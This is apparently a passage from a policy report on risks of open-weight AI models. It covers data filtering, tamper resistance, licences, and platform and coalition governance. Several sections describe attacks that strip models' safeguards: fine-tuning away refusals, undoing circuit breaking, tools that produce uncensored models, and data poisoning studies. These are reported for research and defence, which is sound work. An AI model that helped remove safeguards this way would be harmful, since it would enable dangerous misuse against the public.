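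*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured requests to services that run open-weight models for customers. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received about 32% of the requests for the most-used models, ahead of the newer V3.2 with about 25%. Customers probably kept using the older models because they had already tested them, adjusted their instructions to them and worked out what they cost to run. These customers may treat a safety fix like any other new version, as something that could break a working product.

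Companies that run closed models can force users to switch versions by shutting the old one down, after which its flaws can no longer harm anyone. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that, of 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major companies, 34% used at least one model that its company had shut down by June 2026.

### How flaws pass to derived models

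Many open-weight models are altered versions of others. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the ancestry of 109,211 models and found that about 90% descended from 161 of them. A flaw in one popular model could therefore spread to hundreds or thousands of others.

Correcting 161 models might be manageable, but the maker of each derived model would then have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version. Someone who posted a model two years ago and no longer works on it has little reason to do that.

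Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happened after a different kind of flaw was discovered. By January 2026, a public database had flagged 16,977 models on Hugging Face for security problems in their files. Some use a file format that can run hidden code when a user loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22%) in the code of public software projects. People had also used 136 of them to make 419 further models.

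One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models and had switched only four of these to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that developers had checked where a model came from or whether it was safe to load.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The flagged model that appeared most often was one Hugging Face made for testing software, and a mention in a project's code does not mean anyone was attacked. But a behavioural flaw may be even harder to remove than an unsafe file format, because switching formats leaves a model's answers unchanged, whereas corrected weights may change many answers that a product relies on.

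*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a way to patch fine-tuned models without further training. The study covered 14 small, hand-selected models. If the method works more widely, it could save people from repeating their fine-tuning, but they would still have to learn about the patch and install it.

### Measured harm from altered models

The clearest figures on harmful use concern images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins and colleagues, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the model-sharing website Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues examined more than 2,000 of them in detail, and 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers, and many of the models seemed intended for making sexual images.

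A download count doesn't measure how many images people made or shared, but a single model can produce any number of them. People knew about the danger. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the added risk from open image models considerable in early 2024, and Civitai's rules already appeared to prohibit sexual deepfakes, but those rules were poorly enforced.

Altered open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, as one source for this. Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2025 *Second Key Update*. This finding shows which tools offenders use, but not how many images they would have made without them.

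For language models, researchers have mostly counted altered copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safeguards, on Hugging Face. The number added rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of the total for violating its content policy.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and, separately, 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. The number of originals published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an easier tool for removing safeguards appeared in November 2025.

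Three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies. One later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that the models remained available elsewhere. Removing the three accounts early might have slowed the spread more than removing hundreds of users who had each altered a single model.

An uncensored model can help a novelist or a security tester as well as a criminal. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% of them as plainly malicious. However, it used a single AI system to classify them and did not have people check a sample. The counts suggest that models without safeguards are easy to find, but they don't measure how many crimes the models made possible.

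### Filtering the training data

Since nobody can correct the copies that other people keep, some researchers try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the British AI Security Institute. It filtered the training data as follows:

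1. **Listing the terms.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.
2. **Searching for the terms.** A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of them to need a closer look.
3. **Reading the remainder.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous information.
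4. **Removing documents.** The program discarded documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

A stricter version skips the third step and removes every document that the word search flags. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one, including many harmless ones. In the weaker version, the team used the small language model to keep some flagged documents in the final phase, and removed about 5%.

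The small model used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training. That share should be lower for larger models, because the computing needed for screening depends mostly on the amount of data, while the computing needed for training also rises with the number of weights. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, while guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model could not compare the possible answers.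 On the harder test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in steps, each after a small batch of examples. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer could undo earlier safeguards.

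Fine-tuning on ordinary text also didn't give the filtered models knowledge of dangerous subjects. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of those subjects. This difference matters because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards.

### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with a summary of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so this weakness matters most when a model makes difficult material much easier to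 understand.

Filtering seems to work better for detailed knowledge than for general behaviour. Other studies removed offensive text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude, or comply with a harmful request, without having learned any particular fact. A scientific procedure, however, depends on precise information that appears in relatively few documents.

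Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al.) treats it as an open question whether filtering could limit hacking without making a model worse at defence. The question is particularly relevant to models such as GLM-5.3.

The experiment used small models that, without filtering, scored just over 50% on the original biology test, and better-designed tampering might have done more damage. The team's longest fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data could be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. It is unclear how much this would deter a well-funded group.

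Filtering also has to happen before training. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, filtering can keep it out of the developer's next model but can't remove it from the current one.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with good technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to train a similar model from scratch.

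The team trained away the model's refusals until it complied with almost every unsafe request. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

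The hacking version improved only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that the altered models did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

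Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models the same way, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. The results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The results apply to a 2025 model, and open-weight models have since become much better at hacking.

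### Why the two studies disagree on filtering

OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, reusing a filter for hazardous material from GPT-4o and taking about half as much data from several biology datasets. To see whether this helped, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the team concluded that reducing the data had no substantial effect.

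| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Removed documents that contained at least two listed terms, or most of them | Used an older filter and roughly halved several biology datasets |
| Models compared | The same design, with and without filtering | gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, two different models |
| Size of the filtered model | 6.9 billion weights | About 120 billion weights |
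| Finding | Much less knowledge of the target subject | No substantial difference |

Removing half of the data is much less effective than trying to remove all of it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a fact appears in 40 documents. Removing half of them at random leaves about 20, and a model may learn the fact almost as well from 20 documents as from 40. The chance that the fact disappears completely is about one in a trillion. A filter that catches 98% of such documents leaves fewer than one on average and has about a 45% chance of removing the fact completely.

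The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues also better isolates the effect of filtering. They changed the data and kept the model's design the same, so filtering is the most likely cause of the difference. gpt-oss and o4-mini could differ in many ways, including the rest of their training data, and some of these differences could have hidden an effect. Both models may also have had the filter for hazardous material, in which case comparing them measured only the effect of the halving.

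Model size could matter too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the target knowledge more in larger models, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. According to the paper, developers of biological models already rely on filtering. For example, the training data for Evo 2, which learns from DNA, leaves out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Before this paper, nobody had tested how well such filters resist tampering in biological models.

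The evidence therefore supports filtering out a well-defined subject thoroughly, at least in small language models, but gives little reason to expect partial filtering to help much. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't say how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it, which makes a more exact comparison difficult.

### Training models to resist tampering

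Other methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, or to make it hard to add back. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but *TamperBench* (2026) notes that the best survive only several hundred when outsiders test them. Bengio and colleagues' *Second Key Update* cites cases in which fewer than 100 examples reversed the removal.

*TamperBench* attributes part of the problem to inconsistent testing, because researchers use different attacks and measures of success. It provides a common set of tests and applies nine forms of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A developer who tests a defence only against the attack it was designed to stop may be badly misled about how well it works.

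In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress medical knowledge while training a model. They filtered out medical text, but at intervals used some of it to push the model's weights away from learning the subject. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

The result is promising, but the model is small, and most users would want it to know about medicine, so a practical version would have to target a much narrower subject. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars. If an attack costs $50, a 20-fold increase brings it to $1,000, which would stop some people but few organised groups. When the subject is secret or obscure, finding the extra text needed for the attack may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

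*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how to interpret such results, using the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published. Rewriting some of the unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form made that model relearn the material more slowly than the filtered one, without changing its training data or answers. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because it can also result from how the weights are arranged. The finding that the filtered models knew less to begin with still stands.

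### How much developers publish about their safeguards

Other people can improve a safeguard only if they know how it works. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten language models. From each of ten leading organisations, they chose the 2025 model with the most downloads as of October 2025. They also looked at six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many reports mention each safeguard.

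| Safeguard | Ten language models | Six image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing deliberately altered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Methods for tracing copies | 0 | 0 |

Only nine of the 80 possible entries are filled. The one model with published tests of altered versions is gpt-oss. Even on training data, the reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have at most three sentences about safety. The report for IBM's Granite 3.3 has a section on it, and those for gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 each have about a paragraph. Some of these passages describe data for later safety training, which probably gives less protection against tampering.

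A missing entry doesn't prove that a developer did nothing, and the survey didn't assess whether the reported measures worked. It also predates some changes, such as the staged release of GLM-5.3. But it does show a weakness in the argument that open models let everyone improve safety together. A developer can publish the weights and still keep its safety methods private, so outsiders have to work out what it did or start again.

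### Repairs that openness speeds up

Some fixes don't require replacing a model. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, for example, have published the guard models Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard, which work like WildGuard at DEF CON. A company can add or update one without changing its main model, so it avoids much of the retesting that makes people keep old versions.

A guard model could change the result in the invented example of a thousand clinics, where the open model led to 164,000 clinic-days of exposure and the closed one to 100,000. Suppose someone publishes a guard model on day 20 that filters out the faulty dosage advice, and it is so easy to install that 800 clinics add it that day. The other 200 run the flawed model without it until the end of the year. Total exposure falls to 89,000 clinic-days, less than with the closed service. Most of the improvement comes from more clinics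 installing the fix, and only a little from the fix arriving ten days sooner. But a guard model does nothing against someone who wants dangerous answers, because that person can switch it off.

Published models also help researchers correct one another's defences. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method from earlier published work, and found that the two together resisted some attacks better than either did alone. They released their models and code, but not the documents they had filtered out. Fourteen months later, other researchers used those models to show that slow relearning can be misleading. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini in the same way, because o4-mini's weights are closed.

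Closed developers use outsiders' work as well. The *Second Key Update*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from open-weight models, and that open research also learns from closed systems. It doesn't name particular cases, so it is hard to say how often this happens or how much time it saves. In OpenAI's own study, researchers used Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, to decide when to stop training the hacking version of gpt-oss, and used public biology questions from WMDP to train the biology version. Outsiders can write tests like these without having a model's weights, so these examples support the case for open research more than the case for open weights.

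## Rules that open model communities have set for themselves

BigScience tried to deal with outdated copies by contract. In July 2022 it published BLOOM, a multilingual language model, under a licence that asks users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". BigScience also reserved the right to restrict a copy remotely if its user broke the licence, but downloaded weights give it no way to do so. BigCode, the related project for programming models, dropped the duty to update from its own licence. BigCode acknowledges in its FAQ that its model has no built-in mechanism for restricting use.

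Open model communities have tried to assign responsibility through licences, rules about training data and public records of their work. Hugging Face also sets rules for the models it hosts.

### Licences with use restrictions

An ordinary open-source licence sets conditions on how people copy and share software, but not on what they use it for. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed adding limits on use that a developer could enforce in court. BigScience (2022) adopted the idea in its Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces the full text, which works as follows:

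1. Anyone may run, copy, alter and share BLOOM free of charge.
2. In return, they agree not to use it for 13 listed purposes. One is "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Others include harassment, impersonation and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.
3. Anyone who shares BLOOM or an altered version, or runs it as a service for others, must include the same restrictions in their own terms. This also applies to a new model that someone trains to imitate BLOOM's answers.

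If the thousand clinics in the earlier example had used BLOOM, they would all have broken its licence as soon as they gave dosage advice, even if the advice was correct. A clinic that read the terms might have chosen another model, but BigScience would have had no way to detect one that ignored them.

BigCode wrote a new version of the licence, OpenRAIL-M, for StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion weights that it released in May 2023. This version adds a ban on using the model to generate or spread malware. The ban has no explicit exemption for testing, but BigCode explains that "malware" already implies an intent to harm, so a researcher who tests whether StarCoder can write it probably doesn't break the ban. Anyone who shares an altered StarCoder must provide documentation at least as good as the original's, which helps the next user learn about known weaknesses.

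BigScience asked the public to comment on its license restrictions. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that project member yjernite opened, one user objected to the rule that machine-generated text must carry a notice "in any context". BigCode's later version of the rule applies only to material that someone makes public, though it is unclear whether the objection led to the change.

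### Whether people followed the licences

Developers took up RAIL licences quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted how many of the licensed models on Hugging Face used them. They made a similar count a year later in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of licensed models |
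|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12% |

The number of models with RAIL licences almost doubled after January 2024, but their share halved because other licences spread faster. These figures don't show how many developers chose the restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a RAIL licence, and anyone who fine-tuned it had to keep the terms. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL model in the 2024 count, so many of them probably inherited their licence.

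McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. The developers wanted to publish their work openly but worried about how people would use it. They found it hard to draft a licence, and one called it "not our expertise".

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens to a model's licence terms when programmers build on it. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that use popular models from Hugging Face, and checked that the code runs the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. When a model had a special machine-learning licence, a category that includes RAIL, only 0.4% of projects kept the obligations. Most of the others had an ordinary permissive licence.

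This figure probably overstates the number of real violations. Many projects contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it, and it is debatable whether publishing such code counts as distributing the model. A project can also drop the terms without doing anything they forbid. But RAIL licences depend on each person passing the restrictions on to the next, and most programmers apparently don't. Jewitt and colleagues found that a different choice of licence would resolve 86% of the conflicts between models and projects, which suggests that the conflicts come more from carelessness than from defiance.

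Misuse is even harder to count. McDuff and colleagues (2025) call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". A scan of someone's code can reveal that it uses a RAIL model, but not whether that person is using the model to harass someone. McDuff and colleagues suggest putting identifying marks in a model or its output and providing public channels for complaints.

Some developers do pass on the terms. In *License*, a user named Asaf-Yehudai asked the makers of StarChat, a chatbot based on StarCoder, for a more permissive licence because lawyers thought the existing one could limit commercial use. They replied that a fine-tuned version has to inherit the original licence. They worked at Hugging Face, which had helped to create StarCoder, so this is weak evidence of how developers with no ties to StarCoder behave.

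Enforcing a RAIL licence also requires someone willing to go to court. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide from Responsible AI Licenses, the volunteer initiative behind RAIL, leaves enforcement to each licensor and argues that the restrictions can deter people even if nobody enforces them. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large group of volunteers with no obvious person to bring a case. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) wonders whether the licence's drafters wanted to pursue unethical users or mainly to express concern. A victim of harassment probably could not sue under the licence because they have not signed it. There seems to be no public record of a court case over the misuse of BLOOM or StarCoder.

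### The open-source objection

BigCode and Responsible AI Licenses both state that RAIL licences are not open-source, because an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose. In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation went further and called RAIL licences unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its main arguments. The foundation objects that the licences do not require developers to publish training data, settings or source code, so a company can look responsible while keeping power over its users. It also argues that restrictions stop people from using a program for the common good.

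The complaint about missing materials matters for safety because outsiders need them to trace a flaw. It applies less to StarCoder, whose developers published the training data and code, than to a company that publishes only weights under a RAIL licence. BLOOM's medical rule illustrates the other complaint, because a doctor who carefully tests and corrects a medical version of the model breaks the licence just as a careless app developer does.

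Defenders reply that, besides the threat of a lawsuit, a licence shows everyone who receives the model what its makers consider acceptable. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it a "carrier of norms". A model card could do this without restricting anyone, but as McDuff and colleagues point out, a card cannot be enforced, though the difference is small in practice if nobody enforces the licence.

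### Opt-outs and personal data in StarCoder

BigCode also gave programmers some control over its use of their code. StarCoder's training data came from The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how programmers could withdraw their code.

1. A programmer looks up their GitHub username in a web tool called Am I in The Stack.
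2. If the collection includes their code, they send a removal request from their GitHub account, which lets BigCode check that they own the code's repository.
3. BigCode leaves the code out of future versions of The Stack, which it planned to update every three months.

Only 44 people had opted out of having their code included when BigCode prepared StarCoder's training data. The opt-out tool appeared in November 2022 and BigCode counted requests received by February 2023, so programmers had about three months to use it. In interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, participants liked the tool and nobody wanted to opt out. But many programmers had probably never heard of it. Some of those who did opt out thought BigCode should have asked for permission first.

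A removal request does not delete every copy of the code. Other programmers may have copied it into their own projects, where the original author can't withdraw it. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023. They agreed to switch to newer versions, but BigCode has no obvious way to check whether they have. Removing particular information from a trained model is also unsolved, according to Hughes and colleagues.

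BigCode therefore tried to remove personal data before training. Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys and email addresses in their code by mistake. BigCode used 1,399 online workers in 35 countries, at a total cost of $39,000, to mark such data in 12,000 samples of code. It then used the samples to train a detection model, which scored 90% on a measure called F1. This combines precision, P, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, R, the share of all personal data that the detector flags:

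F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the detector's recall were 90%, it would miss one item in ten, or about 100,000 passwords in a collection with a million. BigCode had tried simpler software that looks for fixed patterns, but found it less accurate, especially for secret keys.

BigCode publishes most of its work, but researchers must apply for access to the marked samples because a thief could easily use them to find passwords.

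### Retroactive opt-outs in Apertus

The developers of Apertus, the Swiss family of fully open models, identified opt-outs from robots.txt files, which website owners can use to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. AI developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so if a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, its articles from 2015 could still be in their datasets.

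Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a stricter rule. They took the million English-language sites and the million other sites that contributed the most text, and retrieved the robots.txt files still available in January 2025. They then applied those files to all their data going back to 2013 and removed whatever was blocked. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The models still came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, so the loss does not seem to have seriously hurt their performance.

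The rule still favours the developer when an owner's wishes are unknown. If a site had no robots.txt file, Hernández-Cano and colleagues treated its text as available. They did not check sites outside the two lists, and an author whose article appears on someone else's site has no say. Blocks that owners placed on AI companies after January 2025 did not affect this version.

The Apertus team handled personal data more simply than BigCode did. It used fixed patterns to find and replace email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers in ordinary text. It did not do this for code and mathematics because the patterns flagged too many harmless strings. However, some of the code came from StarCoder's published training data, so Apertus benefited from BigCode's earlier removal of personal data and the work of people who had opted out.

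Hernández-Cano and colleagues also left about 2% of the word fragments out of the training signal, which makes it harder for a model to memorise long passages word for word. In their tests, this largely prevented Apertus from repeating passages it had seen as many as 128 times. The technique partly protects people whose data the filters missed.

### Training in public view

BigScience, Ai2 and Marin have also published detailed records of how they trained their models. Other people can use these records to find problems, but how much they can help depends on when they see the records.

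BigScience worked in public from the start, and OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0* describes it as a project open to anyone. Its engineers kept a public diary of their training runs, including an attempt before BLOOM to train a model with 104 billion weights. The diary showed that this training repeatedly became unstable. The engineers suspected the format used to store numbers, which could not represent very large values, and chose a different format for BLOOM. The problem was therefore public before BLOOM's main training began in March 2022.

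Ai2 usually publishes OLMo's data and checkpoints when a model is finished, so a reader who finds a problem can help only with later models. Marin's team, for example, reused Dolmino, a dataset that Ai2 published for the late training of OLMo 2, in its own 32-billion-parameter model. During training, the team found that its copy included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

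Leaked questions normally raise a model's score, but Marin's model did about 22 points worse on GSM8K than the weakest comparable model. Marin explains in its retrospective that the leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, which seems to have made the model worse at the standard format. The team had already changed its software to skip the file, but its computers were still using an older saved copy of the data. The team repeated the last phase of training with other mathematics data and a better shuffling method, and the score rose from about 55% to 69%. It is unclear whether Ai2 had trained OLMo 2 on the same file.

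Outsiders spotted another problem while Marin was still training the model. The loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, repeatedly rose sharply and then recovered. Some people who saw the charts told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team explains in its public report on the jumps that it carried on partly because the loss recovered quickly and the model was doing better than smaller ones had with the same amount of computing.

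The team tried several ways to limit sudden changes to the weights, including one that Luca Soldaini suggested and that OLMo's developers already used, but none solved the problem. After 80,000 training steps and about 2.7 trillion word fragments, the jumps became unavoidable.

The team finally added QK-Norm, a calculation that keeps some of the model's internal numbers from growing too large. The loss recovered within about 10 billion word fragments of training, and the jumps disappeared. Developers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helped large models, so both the warning and the remedy were public before the run failed. But the team had received conflicting advice, and its smaller model had trained well without QK-Norm.

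Marin has since started publishing some predictions before it knows the results. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes how the team announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was slightly lower. Publishing a prediction in advance makes it harder for a developer to change its account afterwards, and developers could do the same for safety tests.

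The problems at BigScience and Marin were faults in training or testing, not dangers to the public. They show that outsiders can read a project's records and respond in time, but testers can't tell from a loss chart whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They need to question a checkpoint. The Apertus records are more directly useful for safety research. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put a small set of artificial examples in the training data to study data poisoning, then published the examples. Because researchers know exactly what was added, they can use Apertus to practise detecting planted material.

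### Hugging Face's platform rules

Hugging Face can restrict access to a model because it controls the download page. Its gated access system also lets developers require people to log in and accept terms before downloading, or approve each request individually. BigCode asked users to accept a licence before they could download StarCoder, and it uses individual approval for its annotated personal data. People who have accepted the terms can less easily claim they didn't know them, but they can still leak the files.

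Hugging Face also scans files for malware and warns users about suspicious ones. BigCode reported that ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, had flagged 142 data files in The Stack, and cautioned developers about using them. A warning may be enough for a collection of code, where malware is only text until somebody runs it. BigCode also advises repeating the scan with current software and considering a different scanner, because researchers may not recognise some malware until after a dataset is released.

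The scans can also miss malware in models. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the scanner had not flagged. The attackers had damaged the files so the scanner could not process them properly, but a user's computer would run the malicious code before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report and improved its scanner.

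Hugging Face staff have to use more judgement under the content policy, which covers illegal and abusive material among other things. The best-known removal was that of GPT-4chan in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously abusive section of the website 4chan and used it to run bots that posted there. After researchers objected, Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads.

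Kilcher's model was easy to find because he had publicised it himself. Most models attract far less attention, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged few of the uncensored language models it hosted.

### Who decides, and what happens to people who ignore the rules

BigCode has a written procedure for settling disputes. Members first try to agree within their working group. If they can't, the group's leader organises a discussion, and the steering committee decides as a last resort. Harm de Vries of the software company ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee. Their companies also provided the computing power and the equivalent of about six full-time employees.

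By May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants, with members in 62 countries, but it accepted only people who had a professional research background and could commit time to the project. Hobbyists whose code was in The Stack could opt out of the dataset but generally could not join the group that made the rules.

Marin is easier to join because it invites anyone who shares its aims to contribute, and it records its experiments as public discussions on GitHub. In the disagreement about the unstable loss, however, outsiders could only comment, and the team running the computers made the decision. BigScience's participants worked out BLOOM's licence over several conversations. Ai2 controls OLMo's development, and researchers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich lead Apertus.

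People who disagree with an open-source project can fork it, which means copying its code and starting their own version. Fully open models can also be forked because their data and code are published, but training a large one from scratch can cost millions of dollars. A critic who objects to a choice in the training data may therefore have little choice but to persuade the original developer to change it.

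BigCode's members must follow a code of conduct, and its *How we manage IP* requires an OpenRAIL licence for every model the project produces. BigCode's governance card does not list penalties for members who break the rules. In practice, a project can reject someone's work or stop collaborating with them, which matters to a person who wants to keep contributing.

Someone who only downloads a model has less to lose. If that person removes StarCoder's licence and posts an altered copy on Hugging Face, BigCode can ask Hugging Face to take it down. If they post it elsewhere, BigCode may have to identify them and sue, possibly in a country whose courts have never considered such a licence. A company with a reputation and a legal department has far more reason to avoid a lawsuit than an anonymous criminal does.

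## How the AI Alliance approaches safety

The AI Alliance is a coalition of organisations, while the members of BigCode and Marin work together on particular models. The Alliance can set rules for the projects it runs, but its members keep control of the models they build elsewhere. Its founders promised that working together would help people spot risks early. IBM's announcement, quoted in Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023), said that sharing more information would help the community identify specific risks and reduce them before a product comes out.

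### From a coalition to two non-profits

The Alliance started in December 2023 without settled governance. Darío Gil, then IBM's research director, told Fortune (2023) that the founders had so far focused on recruiting organisations and agreeing on objectives. They planned to form technical working groups next, and perhaps an independent non-profit. The table shows the coalition's growth as reported in its first annual review and later statements such as *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*.

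| Date | Size | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | More than 50 members and collaborators | Governance undecided |
| December 2024 | More than 140 members in 23 countries | A steering committee and 12 major working groups |
| June 2025 | More than 180 members | Two non-profits, each with its own board |
| Mid-2026 | 205 members in 29 countries | The same two non-profits, with more than 100 projects |

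In June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had divided its work between a charity and a trade association. The charity, AI Alliance Community, supports research, education and open-source projects. The AI Alliance Association works on policy and industry standards. (Its legal name is AI Alliance Innovation Association, according to the AI Alliance (2026) privacy policy.)

Companies pay to join the AI Alliance's association, and those that pay most have the most say over its policy work. The association offers Platinum members, its top tier, a seat on the policy steering committee, while Gold members can vote for the committee. The fees fund a public awareness campaign, publications, briefings for Congress and government agencies, and a proposed policy framework, none of which is safety testing. The association tells potential members that regulation could "significantly block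 open source AI models" and that its opponents are well funded.

### Who can decide what

The AI Alliance prefers light rules and leaves most decisions to the people who do the work. Its governance summary describes how it divides authority.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The two boards | Money, legal matters, the requirements for projects, and exceptions to the standard licences |
| Steering committee | Advice on strategy, and oversight of the projects as a group |
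| Project leaders | Day-to-day technical decisions |
| Member organisations | Their own models, and which parts of the Alliance's work to join |

The Alliance runs some projects itself and supports others that a member controls. Each of these projects must name its leaders, explain how it makes decisions, disclose where its code, data and funding come from, and normally publish its results under an open licence. Its leaders must also accept a code of conduct that commits them to safe and responsible development. The rules list no safety test that a model must pass before release. The Alliance can provide optional red teaming for a member's project.

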